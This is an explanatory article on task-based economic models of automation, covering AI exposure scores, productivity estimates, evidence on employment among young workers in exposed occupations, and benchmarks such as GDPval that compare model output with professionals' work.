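# Task-based models of automation and the uneven reach of AI across jobs

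## Tasks and comparative advantage: how the model works

The task-based model of automation describes production as many separate tasks, each of which a firm assigns to whichever worker or machine does it more cheaply. Older models instead treat labour and machinery as two inputs with fixed roles. Labour economists developed the task model to explain how computers and robots affected wages, and they now apply it to artificial intelligence as well. The model bears on whether AI will reach human level in many kinds of work at once or in some kinds long before others. Writers on AI safety often lean towards the first view, while economists who use the task model mostly lean towards the second.

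### Tasks, skills and occupations

*The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work that produces output, and a skill as a worker's capability for performing tasks. Autor's example of a changing job is the airline gate agent. Printing a boarding pass and rerouting a passenger after a cancelled flight are tasks. Patience with angry people and knowledge of the fare rules are skills, which the agent uses in several tasks. "Gate agent" is the occupation, a bundle of tasks that one person does for one wage.

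Machines take over tasks, but seldom whole occupations. Check-in machines now dispense boarding passes and assign seats, and the same technology helps gate agents find alternative flights and issue new tickets quickly. The gate agent's job still exists, but its mix of tasks has changed, so the question of whether machines replace gate agents has to be answered task by task.

### How economists built the model

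Joseph Zeira described an early version of this model in 1998. In his economy, as summarised in the survey *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), output is made from many products, each of which either labour or capital can make. Growth comes from inventions that move products from labour to capital.

In 2003, Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace workers in routine tasks, which a person can carry out by following explicit rules, such as doing sums or storing and retrieving records. They argued that computers make workers more productive in nonroutine tasks, such as solving an unfamiliar problem or explaining something complicated to a client.

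In this model, a task is "routine" if a machine can do it by following rules that someone has written out. Mopping a floor is repetitive for a janitor, but it isn't routine in this sense because a machine has to recognise objects and adapt to every room, which computer scientists found very hard. Autor and a colleague once asked workers in a survey how much of their day they spent on short, repetitive tasks. Cleaners, guards and food service workers reported about as much as clerks did, and Autor later called the effort naive. Which tasks count as routine also depends on the computers of the time. Present AI systems learn from examples, so nobody has to write out the rules first, and they draft letters and answer customers, work that nobody would have called routine in 2003.

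In 2011 Daron Acemoglu and Autor put the tasks in a line from the simplest to the most complex and divided workers into three groups, with low, middle and high skills. Each group does the tasks in which it has a comparative advantage. They then supposed that machines become cheaper than people for some tasks in the middle of the line. They chose the middle because clerks and machine operators, mostly people without a four-year degree, did much of the work that programmers could codify. The displaced workers move into tasks they are less good at and compete with the people who already do them, and their own wages may fall. Employment shifts towards the top and the bottom, a pattern called polarisation that economists had already found in the United States and many European countries.

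In a model with automation alone, labour's share of income (the part of national income that goes to workers) would shrink without end, but for most of the past two centuries it did not. From 2018 Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo therefore added new tasks, which are kinds of work that did not exist before and that firms give to people. Radiology, for example, became a large occupation only after advances in radiography. According to Autor, people tend to get such work first because they can improvise when something unfamiliar goes wrong, while a machine can do only tasks that somebody has already mastered and codified.

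### The production function and the assignment rule

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies a compact version of the model to AI, and reaches an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP, output per unit of labour and capital combined) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Its production function has two lines:

Y = B(N) · [ ∫₀ᴺ y(z)^((σ−1)/σ) dz ]^(σ/(σ−1))

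y(z) = A_L · γ_L(z) · l(z) + A_K · γ_K(z) · k(z)

Y is total output, z labels a task, N is the range of tasks in the economy, and y(z) is the amount of task z that gets done. The integral adds up the contributions of all the tasks, and B(N) lets overall productivity vary with the range of tasks. In the second line, l(z) and k(z) are the labour and the capital (machines or software) that firms put into task z. A_L and A_K measure how productive labour and capital are in general, and the two γ terms measure how productive each is at task z in particular.

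The plus sign in the second line means that a worker and a machine are perfect substitutes within a single task. Acemoglu and colleagues admit this is a simplification, since a carpenter needs a hammer and a robot needs someone to maintain it, but they treat maintenance as a separate task.

Substitution between tasks is harder. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, scarce tasks limit output. For example, a phone maker with twice as many screens but no extra batteries can make few extra phones. Acemoglu and colleagues, who write λ for the same quantity, take a value of 0.5 from a study of Danish manufacturing. If σ is 0.5 and half of all tasks become ten times as abundant while the other half stay the same, output rises by about 82%, and it can never more than double, however abundant the first half becomes.

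Firms choose between labour and capital by comparing costs. If w is the wage and R is the price of using a unit of capital, task z goes to capital when

R / (A_K · γ_K(z)) < w / (A_L · γ_L(z))

that is, when capital's cost per unit of the task is below labour's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gate agent earns $30 an hour and has three tasks.

| Task | Agent's output per hour | Agent's cost per unit | Machine's cost per unit | Machine's cost after it halves |
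|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing a boarding pass | 60 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Rebooking a passenger | 10 | $3.00 | $4.50 | $2.25 |
| Helping a frail passenger to board | 6 | $5.00 | $40.00 | $20.00 |

At the starting prices, the machine issues the boarding passes and the agent does the rest. When the machine's cost halves for every task, only rebooking moves to the machine, which can now do it for $2.25, compared with $3.00 for the agent. Helping frail passengers would stay with the agent until the machine's cost fell to an eighth of its starting level.

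Comparative advantage determines the order in which tasks move from workers to machines. A worker or machine has a comparative advantage in the tasks where its cost is lowest relative to the other's. The machine costs a fifth as much as the agent for boarding passes, one and a half times as much for rebooking and eight times as much for helping the frail passenger. As machines get cheaper at all tasks, they take over these three in that order.

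Whether a task is automated depends as much on wages as on engineering, so a machine that can do a task will not necessarily be used for it. If the agent earned $20 an hour, rebooking by hand would cost $2.00, and the agent would keep the task even after the price cut. Autor gives the real example of Nissan, which used robots heavily in its Japanese car plants and much less in India, where it had access to much the same robots but wages were about a tenth as high.

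### Four kinds of technology

Halving the machine's cost moved rebooking to the machine and made boarding passes, which the machine already issued, even cheaper. Acemoglu and colleagues separate these two effects because they affect workers differently.

Automation proper is the case of rebooking, where a machine takes over a task that people did before. It lowers labour's share of income in every version of the model. Its effect on wages is the sum of a gain and a loss. In the simplest version, in which displaced workers cannot move into other groups' tasks, the change in a group's wage is

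% change in wage = (1/σ) × (% change in output − % of the group's tasks lost)

The first term in the brackets is the productivity effect, in which cheaper production raises output and so increases demand for the work that people still do. The second is the displacement effect. With σ at 0.5, if a group loses 5% of its tasks while output grows by 2%, its wages fall by about 6%. Average wages still rise, but this result depends on competitive markets, constant returns to scale and a supply of machines that expands freely at a fixed price.

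How automation affects workers depends heavily on how much it saves. If the rebooking software cost $2.95 per passenger, the airline would still adopt it, and it would save five cents. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such cases "so-so" automation, and point out in *A task-based approach to inequality* (2022) that these tend to hurt workers more than the brilliant machines of popular debate do. The agents lose the task, and hardly anyone gains. A group's pay is most at risk when the savings are small, the losses fall mainly on that group, and its members cannot easily move into work that others do. If they can move, the loss spreads, and people whose own tasks have not been automated may earn less because of the new competition.

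A different kind of technology augments workers, raising their productivity in tasks they keep. The standard example is a better drill, which may not raise the wages of people who drill. When σ is below 1, customers do not want much more drilling even if it becomes cheaper, so its price falls by more than output per worker rises. Much of the benefit goes to workers in other tasks. Labour's share does not change in the simple version of the model, and in the fuller version it can rise or fall slightly.

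Workers fare better when machines improve at tasks already automated than when machines take over new ones. No group loses tasks, output grows, and every group's wage rises. The effect on labour's share is small and can be positive or negative, although in the simple version of the model with σ below 1 the share rises.

New tasks raise both the wages of the workers who get them and labour's share of income. They spread workers' hours over more kinds of work, which avoids the fall in prices that limits the gain from a better tool. Other groups can also benefit by taking over tasks that workers leave when they move up into new ones.

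### What automation did to American wages, 1980 to 2016

Acemoglu and colleagues tested these predictions on 500 groups of US workers, defined by education, gender, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the US. They estimated how far robots, specialised machinery and specialised software had lowered labour's share in each industry. They then assigned the lost tasks to groups according to how much of the industry's routine work each group did in 1980. They measured new tasks by counting new job titles in official lists of occupations from 1977, 1991 and 2000.

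By this measure, American workers lost an average of 19% of their tasks to automation over the period. Workers without a college degree lost 20 to 30%, while graduates were mostly unaffected. A loss of 10% of a group's tasks was associated with a 12% fall in its hourly wage relative to other groups and 8.2% fewer hours worked per person. An extra 10% in new tasks was associated with an 8.5% relative wage gain and 26% more hours.

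Acemoglu and colleagues report that automation and new tasks together account for 67 to 84% of the changes in wages between groups. The 67% figure is cleaner because it comes from a regression that includes only those two variables. A regression that explains 84% also controls for education, gender and shifts between industries, and the two task measures account for 78 to 80 percentage points of that total. Both shares are very large for two variables. Proxies for the older explanation, that technology made educated workers more productive, add only a few points.

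These are relative wages, so the regressions would not detect a rise in everyone's pay by the same percentage. To estimate actual pay, Acemoglu and colleagues added competition between groups and assumed that automating a task cuts its cost by 30%, a figure taken from studies of industrial robots. They estimated that automation raised average real wages by about 4.4% over the whole period, with a loss of 4.3% for high school graduates and a gain of 22.9% for people with postgraduate degrees. The 30% is a guess for most industries, so the averages are less reliable than the ranking of groups.

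Many more Americans went to college in these decades, which should have lowered graduates' relative pay. It rose instead, so demand must have shifted towards graduates by much more than the wage figures alone suggest. Automation and new tasks explain only about 17% of that larger shift, and about 82% remains unexplained. The estimated effects on hours are also larger than the model can account for. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that both problems arise from their assumption that labour markets are fully competitive.

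It is less clear how far new tasks have made up for automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo used changes in labour's share within industries and found that the two roughly balanced for four decades after the Second World War, but that automation has far outpaced new tasks since the 1980s. Counting job titles gives a more favourable result, with workers gaining 22% in new tasks on average, against the 19% they lost. The disagreement is hard to resolve with either measure, because a new title need not mean new work and an industry's labour share can fall for reasons unrelated to automation.

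### Uneven ability is an assumption

All of this evidence concerns robots, machine tools and office software. It supports the model's account of what happens to wages once machines have taken over certain tasks, but it does not show which tasks AI can do, or when.

The production function represents what machines can do with a single term, γ_K(z), the productivity of capital at each task, which the economist has to supply. Acemoglu and colleagues set it to zero for tasks where technology does not yet allow machines to replace workers. They also assume that every group of workers has some tasks that no other group and no machine can do. This guarantees that no group becomes redundant and rules out an economy in which capital does everything, a case that is important to people who expect very general AI. Jones and Tonetti, who use a similar model to simulate future automation by AI, let the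 productivity of capital and labour change at a different pace in each task. They calibrate the model on historical evidence, so the past record of automation is one of its inputs.

The model's predictions about automation depend on the machine abilities an economist assumes. Uneven abilities produce uneven automation. If AI is instead assumed to improve enormously at every task within the same two years, the same assignment rule gives most tasks to machines almost at once, wherever machines are also cheap enough. Evidence that AI must advance unevenly therefore has to come from the tasks themselves. Autor warned in 2013 against confident forecasts of the "future of work" based on what he called a very modest understanding, and his warning still applies to anyone who treats the task model as that evidence.

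## Exposure: estimating which jobs AI can reach

Many economists use exposure scores to estimate what AI can do at each task. A task is exposed if AI could save much of the time a person spends on it, even if no firm automates it. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

### How a task gets its score

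Eloundou and colleagues started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. They called a task exposed if access to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, would cut the time a worker of average skill needs for it by at least half at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if the recipient would not notice or care that a model had helped. They admit that the threshold of one half is somewhat arbitrary. They set it high because they expected real savings to be smaller than the estimates.

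Labellers then put each task in one of three categories:

- **E0, no exposure.** The model saves less than half the time or makes the work worse. Repairing factory equipment is an example.
- **E1, the model alone.** A chat window is enough to halve the time, as in translating a text or summarising a document of moderate length.
- **E2, the model plus added software.** The model alone is not enough, but someone could build a program around it that would be, such as a tool that searches a company's own files.

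People and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, labelled the tasks separately. The human labellers were the authors and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. People and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was E1, but labelling at random would have produced about 75% agreement, because each side gave that label to only about 15% of tasks. They agreed 82% of the time on whether a task was exposed at all, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

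Three formulas turn the labels into a score for an occupation:

α = share of tasks labelled E1

β = share labelled E1 + ½ × share labelled E2

ζ = share labelled E1 + share labelled E2

Interpreters and translators, for example, have an α of 76.5% and a β of 82.4% on the human labels. An occupation with 17 tasks would get these scores if 13 were E1, two were E2 and two were E0. Then α is 13/17, β is (13 + 1)/17, and ζ is 15/17, or about 88%. All 17 tasks count equally, however much they matter to the job. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring task importance produces some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers. In some calculations they gave double weight to tasks that O*NET marks as core.

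### Why the published figures differ so much

The 2023 preprint became known for its estimates that about 80% of US workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed and about 19% have at least half. In 2024 the journal *Science* published a revised version, also called *GPTs are GPTs*, which estimated that 1.8% of jobs could have over half their tasks affected by the model alone, and just over 46% could when added software is also counted.

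Most of the difference comes from the choice of formula. The table shows how many occupations or jobs have more than half their tasks exposed under each formula.

| Formula | Occupations, 2023 preprint (human labels) | Jobs, 2024 *Science* version |
|---|---|---|
| α (model alone) | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| β (added software at half weight) | 21.6% | – |
| ζ (added software at full weight) | 47.3% | just over 46% |

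The preprint's 19% figure uses β and counts workers instead of occupations. The 80% figure also uses β, but with a much lower threshold of one task in ten.

The gap between 1.8% and 46% therefore depends on software that hardly anyone had built in 2023. Labellers were to choose E2 if such software was "easy to imagine". Their instructions also described a model that could take in only 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year unless the user supplied it. Current models can process whole books and search the web, so the higher figure is now the better guide to what AI can speed up. Even so, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, calculated from the same task labels that AI could do only about 1% of jobs entirely and had no potential to replace workers in 29%.

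### Better-paid jobs and richer countries

Robots and office software mostly took tasks from Americans without a college degree, but language models can reach more of the tasks in jobs that usually require one. The average β is 6% in jobs that need little or no preparation, such as dishwashing, where median pay is about $30,000. It rises to 47% in jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree, where median pay is about $77,000, and is slightly lower, at 43%, in jobs that need the longest training, such as pharmacist or lawyer. Eloundou and colleagues found 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, nearly all of them manual, including stonemasons, roof bolters and motorcycle mechanics.

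The same pattern holds between countries. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) took exposure scores from researchers at the International Labour Organization and weighted them by the number of people in each occupation in 141 countries. Richer countries were considerably more exposed. Luxembourg, with its large financial sector, scored 0.37, which is 2.6 times the score of Burundi, where most people farm. The share of white-collar workers alone accounts for 91% of the variation between countries. Women are more exposed than men in 91% of countries, because more of them do office and sales work.

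These national scores are calculated as if an occupation involved the same tasks everywhere. They also leave out wages, although low pay can hold back automation, as at Nissan's plants in India. Actual use differs far more between countries than exposure does. Murugan and colleagues estimate that a country with a score 0.10 higher uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about twelve times as much per working-age person.

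### From exposure to productivity: the 0.66% estimate

Acemoglu used exposure to estimate how much AI will add to TFP in ten years. The calculation relies on Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 5% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy gains about 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. Little else affects the gain when changes are small, but the elasticity of substitution, σ, matters when they are large. When σ is below 1, spending shifts away from the tasks that have become cheap, so each further cut in their cost adds less.

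With Acemoglu's inputs, the gain is

20% × 23% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

The 20% is the share of tasks exposed to AI, which Acemoglu derived from the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. The 23% is the share of exposed tasks that firms could profitably automate within the ten years, and it comes from a study of computer vision (programs that interpret images). The 14.4% is the average saving in total costs on those tasks. Two early experiments, one with customer service agents and one with professional writers, suggested savings of about 27% in labour costs, which make up a little over half of total costs.

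Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53%, arguing that the experiments covered easy tasks. He expected smaller savings in harder tasks, which often have no agreed measure of success for a model to learn from.

The result is only as reliable as its three inputs. If firms could profitably automate half of the exposed tasks instead of 23%, the gain would be 20% × 50% × 14.4%, or 1.44%. Doubling all three original inputs would multiply the original result by eight, to about 5.3%, which is still only around half a percentage point a year.

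The 23% looks like the weakest estimate. A firm that wanted a vision system usually had to pay for one built around its own product or process, which cost too much for many small tasks. A general language model needs much less customization. The 20% comes from labels that assumed the limited model of 2023, and the 14.4% comes from experiments with models that are now several generations old. Progress since then pushes all three estimates up.

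Recent data on use also make it hard to see Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66% rise in TFP as a ceiling for the whole decade. His first two inputs imply that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks over ten years, and a 27% saving on those would free about 1.2% of labour. Surveys cited in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) found that employed Americans spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their work hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Not every saved hour turns into extra output, so this does not show that TFP has already risen by more than 0.66%. Critics separately object that the estimate leaves out AI's effect on science.

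### What the scores leave out

Exposure scores do not distinguish between AI replacing workers and AI helping them. If AI halves the time a translator needs for each text, the agency might employ half as many translators, or it might cut its prices and find twice as many customers. The exposure score is the same in both cases. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately defined exposure this way, so a high score could be good or bad news for the people in the job.

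Averaging the labels also leaves out how tasks depend on one another. Suppose that in one occupation the model alone can speed up half of the tasks and does nothing for the rest, while in another, added software can speed up every task. Both have a β of 50%, but only workers in the first can move their hours to tasks that AI does not affect. Using data from 2010 to 2023, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) showed in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* that firms want less labour in an occupation when its average exposure is high, but that demand falls less when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks.

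The same problem can also make exposure scores too low. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, point out that scoring tasks one by one assumes that a person still coordinates them. An AI agent that plans legal research, finds the cases, drafts the memo and checks the citations also takes over much of a paralegal's coordination, such as deciding what to research first and when to involve a partner, so the job may be less safe than it seems. Gupta and Kumar's argument is more useful than their forecasts, which depend on adoption rates and ability scores that they chose.

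The labels are also old. Economists in 2026 still sort occupations by them, though they record predictions made in early 2023 by a small group of people and one model. The human labellers knew language models well, but most had never done the jobs they were scoring, and they often did not know which occupation an activity belonged to.

Eloundou and colleagues respond to much of this criticism in the paper. They meant the scores to show technical potential, made no forecast of when firms would adopt AI, and warned that law, cost and habit would affect the outcome. This is a fair defence of the paper, but a weaker defence of people who use its scores to forecast job losses.

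### Potential and actual use

The scores predicted where people would use AI. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in a report for Anthropic, matched conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks and found that Eloundou and colleagues had rated 97% of the observed tasks as exposed. But people use Claude for only some of the exposed tasks.

Massenkoff and McCrory built a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if it is exposed in theory and people use Claude for it often enough at work. It counts fully if Claude does it alone and half if Claude helps a person do it. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

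Observed exposure is highest for computer programmers, at 75%, and zero for 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders. Across computer and mathematical occupations it is 33%, while β in the 2023 scores is 94%. Gaps like this exist partly because AI still cannot do some tasks and partly because adoption is slow. For example, in the 2023 labels, authorising prescription refills counts as fully exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a model could speed up this task, but they did not observe Claude doing it.

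The measure covers only one company's product, which programmers use heavily, so it misses work that people do with other models. It matches official job forecasts slightly better than the 2023 scores do. For every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected job growth to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. The 2023 scores alone show no such relationship.

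### Have exposed occupations lost jobs?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. The paper follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, and sorts occupations into five equal groups by their β scores.

They found no general loss of jobs. Employment in these firms grew by about 6% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. For workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Older workers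 show no comparable gap, and exposure has hardly affected base pay. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. AI is a plausible cause because the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks, and they remain after excluding technology firms and computer occupations. But the gap shrinks after controlling for education, some of the trends began around the pandemic, and national surveys show a smaller difference. The 19% figure also overstates the number of missing jobs, because a graduate who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the comparison group.

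Government records show a similar decline. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, compared industries within each state and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed fifth. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to interest rates and other monetary policy. Hiring fell as soon as ChatGPT appeared, which casts some doubt on AI as the cause, since few firms could have reorganised their work around it within months. A review by Brookings, a research institute in Washington, also cites evidence that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall earlier in 2022, when interest rates were rising.

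Studies of the whole workforce mostly find no clear effect of AI on employment. Massenkoff and McCrory found no significant rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, although the rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant difference. These findings are weaker evidence against job losses than they appear. Meng and Chen calculated that if employers had turned every hour saved by AI into job cuts, employment in an occupation would fall by roughly 0.36% for each 1% of its work time done with AI. When they re-estimated a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale that had found no clear effect, they could not rule out a fall of up to 0.39% for each 1%. People still use AI for too little of their work for surveys of this size to detect job losses even if employers had cut jobs to match every hour saved.

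A better test would look at firms that adopted AI, and Danish records make this possible. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from the Danish central bank, compared each firm with its own earlier trend. By late 2025, firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further below trend than firms that had not adopted it. Adopters' employment was 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below in others. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, and again it came through hiring. Meng and Chen cite other Danish research in which the decline among young workers was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged AI use, so the link to adoption remains in dispute. Exposed industries in Denmark have lost jobs overall, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to firms adopting AI.

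## Performance: testing AI on the work itself

Exposure scores do not measure performance, meaning whether a model's work is good enough to use. A labeller can reasonably expect a model to halve the time needed to draft a contract, but the draft can still contain a clause that no lawyer would accept. To measure performance, researchers have to give models real tasks and ask people who do that work for a living to judge the results.

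### GDPval: models against experienced professionals

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, built such a test at OpenAI. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, among them manufacturing, finance, health care and government. Within each sector they chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. GPT-4o labeled each O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency, were digital. This left 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses, film editors and order clerks, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

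Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with files attached, and a finished product made by the expert. One task, for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, is to turn notes and screenshots into a branded PDF that explains how to book the club's guest houses. The average task takes a professional about seven hours, and a few take weeks.

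For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared two unlabelled products, one from a model and one from a human, and judged which was better or whether they were equally good. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so part of any score reflects the judges' taste. The blinding was also imperfect, because one model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name.

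In 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By December, Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) was already discussing a result of 70.9%, and a 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues puts the top model at about 74%. OpenAI has since turned to other tests of professional work. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, gives no GDPval score but reports 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of multistep professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, up from 18.1% for the company's previous model. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

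Performance varied widely by occupation. In the 2025 results, every model did poorly in some occupations, while in others several models came close to the experts. The best models were nearest to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* names software developers, editors and government grants specialists among those whose work the models handled well. Models won most often on tasks of under two hours, and their win rate fell as tasks got longer. Results also differed by format. Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons when the product was a slide deck but only 14% when it was plain text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). The plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, however, so the format may not be the cause.

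AI looks much less capable on a different choice of tasks. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that choosing occupations by their share of GDP is a mistake, because AI will earn most of its early revenue in a few demanding fields. Their test includes chip design, quantitative trading and materials science, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%, which can't be compared directly with GDPval scores because the two tests use different scales. GDPval's selection is more useful for studying effects on ordinary office jobs.

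### The cost of checking

A model that does half of a firm's tasks well cannot simply take over half of them, because someone has to find out which half. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what this costs. Suppose an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R the time to review its product, w the share of tasks it does well enough and H the time the expert needs to do the task alone. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the expert, so M was only about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate was 39%. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. A model 90 times as fast as a person thus saves the person 11% of the time.

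The older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, would have made the expert slower. With these review times, a model has to succeed on about 28% of tasks before trying it saves time. If it succeeded on 74%, the saving would be about 46%, just short of the 50% that Eloundou and colleagues required for a task to count as exposed. Even a model that never failed would leave the expert with 109 minutes of checking. As drafting time falls toward zero, reviewing takes up most of the time that remains, which is the kind of bottleneck the task model predicts when σ is low.

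The formula understates the savings from AI in one respect, because an expert would often correct a weak draft instead of starting again. When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work usable but not as good as the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis. The formula leaves out the harm from those mistakes, which in medicine or law could outweigh all the time saved.

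GDPval also leaves out much of what people do at work, including physical tasks and tasks that depend on talking to other people, on a company's own software or on tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but could not easily write down. The models also do not have to work out what the task is, because the request contains the full context. To see how much this helps, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, removing details such as where in the files to find a figure. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing. A high score on GDPval is therefore good evidence that a model can complete a clearly specified task, such as writing a memo, but much weaker evidence that it can take over a job that includes deciding which tasks need doing.

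### Crashing waves and rising tides

GDPval compares models with experts in 44 occupations. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at the research group MIT FutureTech covered far more kinds of work to see how progress spreads across tasks.

Mertens and colleagues use the terms "crashing wave" and "rising tide" for two shapes of the curve that plots a model's success rate against the time a task takes a person. In a crashing wave, the curve is steep, and models nearly always succeed at tasks below a certain length and nearly always fail at longer ones. A slightly better model raises that length, so people whose tasks are just above it see AI go from useless to reliable within a short time. In a rising tide, the curve is nearly flat, and a better model does somewhat better on short and long tasks alike. This gives workers more warning but leaves them fewer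 unaffected tasks to move to.

To find out which shape fits, the researchers took more than 6,000 O*NET tasks that involve text and wrote up to two concrete examples of each. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example. People with experience of the work gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A 7 means a manager would accept the result without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Across all models, 60% of the responses scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

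The curve was quite flat. For each tenfold increase in task length, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fell by 0.27. A success rate of 60% would therefore drop by 6.6 percentage points, to about 53%. On software and research tasks tested by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, the log-odds fell by 1.08, four times as much, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 34%.

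Mertens and colleagues mostly failed to explain the difference as an artifact of the data. Dropping the shortest tasks from METR's data hardly changed its slope, and errors in people's estimates of task length would have to be implausibly large to account for the difference. They think the most likely reason is that METR's tasks often have one right answer, such as finding a particular bug, while most office tasks have many acceptable ones.

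The results over time also fit the rising tide. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year for tasks of every length from five minutes to 24 hours, and the slope was almost the same for older and newer models. Mertens and colleagues project that, at that pace, models will do most of these tasks acceptably 88 to 97% of the time by 2030. They regard this as a fast scenario because it assumes that progress does not slow.

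The study also reports that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This is a smaller improvement than it sounds, because the curve is so flat that a gain of only about two percentage points in success doubles the length. On METR's steeper curve, doubling it would take about eight points. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure the speed of progress by the change in success rates.

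Differences between kinds of work were moderate. The table gives a selection of job families, the broad groups into which O*NET sorts occupations.

| Job family | Acceptable without edits | Average length of task (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 |
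| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 |

The 69% for repair work, the highest result, applies only to the paperwork around repairs. Before the study began, GPT-4 had screened out every task on which it estimated that a language model would save less than 10% of the time. This is how repair work can rank first even though the exposure scores put motorcycle mechanics at zero. The study shows AI improving across the part of the economy it could already reach, but has no evidence on how fast that part is growing. Each task also came with all the information needed, and the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer, without opening files or consulting anyone.

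A flat curve also shows that length is a poor guide to which text tasks a model can do, but it rules out less than the two terms suggest. A success rate of 60% could mean that a model does every task acceptably six times in ten, or that it always succeeds at six tasks in ten and always fails at the other four. In the second case, the average could rise smoothly while individual tasks switched from constant failure to constant success one after another, with little warning for the people who did them. Still, the breadth of the gains counts against the idea that AI is improving at only a few kinds of office work.

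### Partial and acceptable work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to gather context and use tools for themselves. Epoch graded the results against a list of requirements that a human employee's work would also have to meet. The two highest-scoring models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

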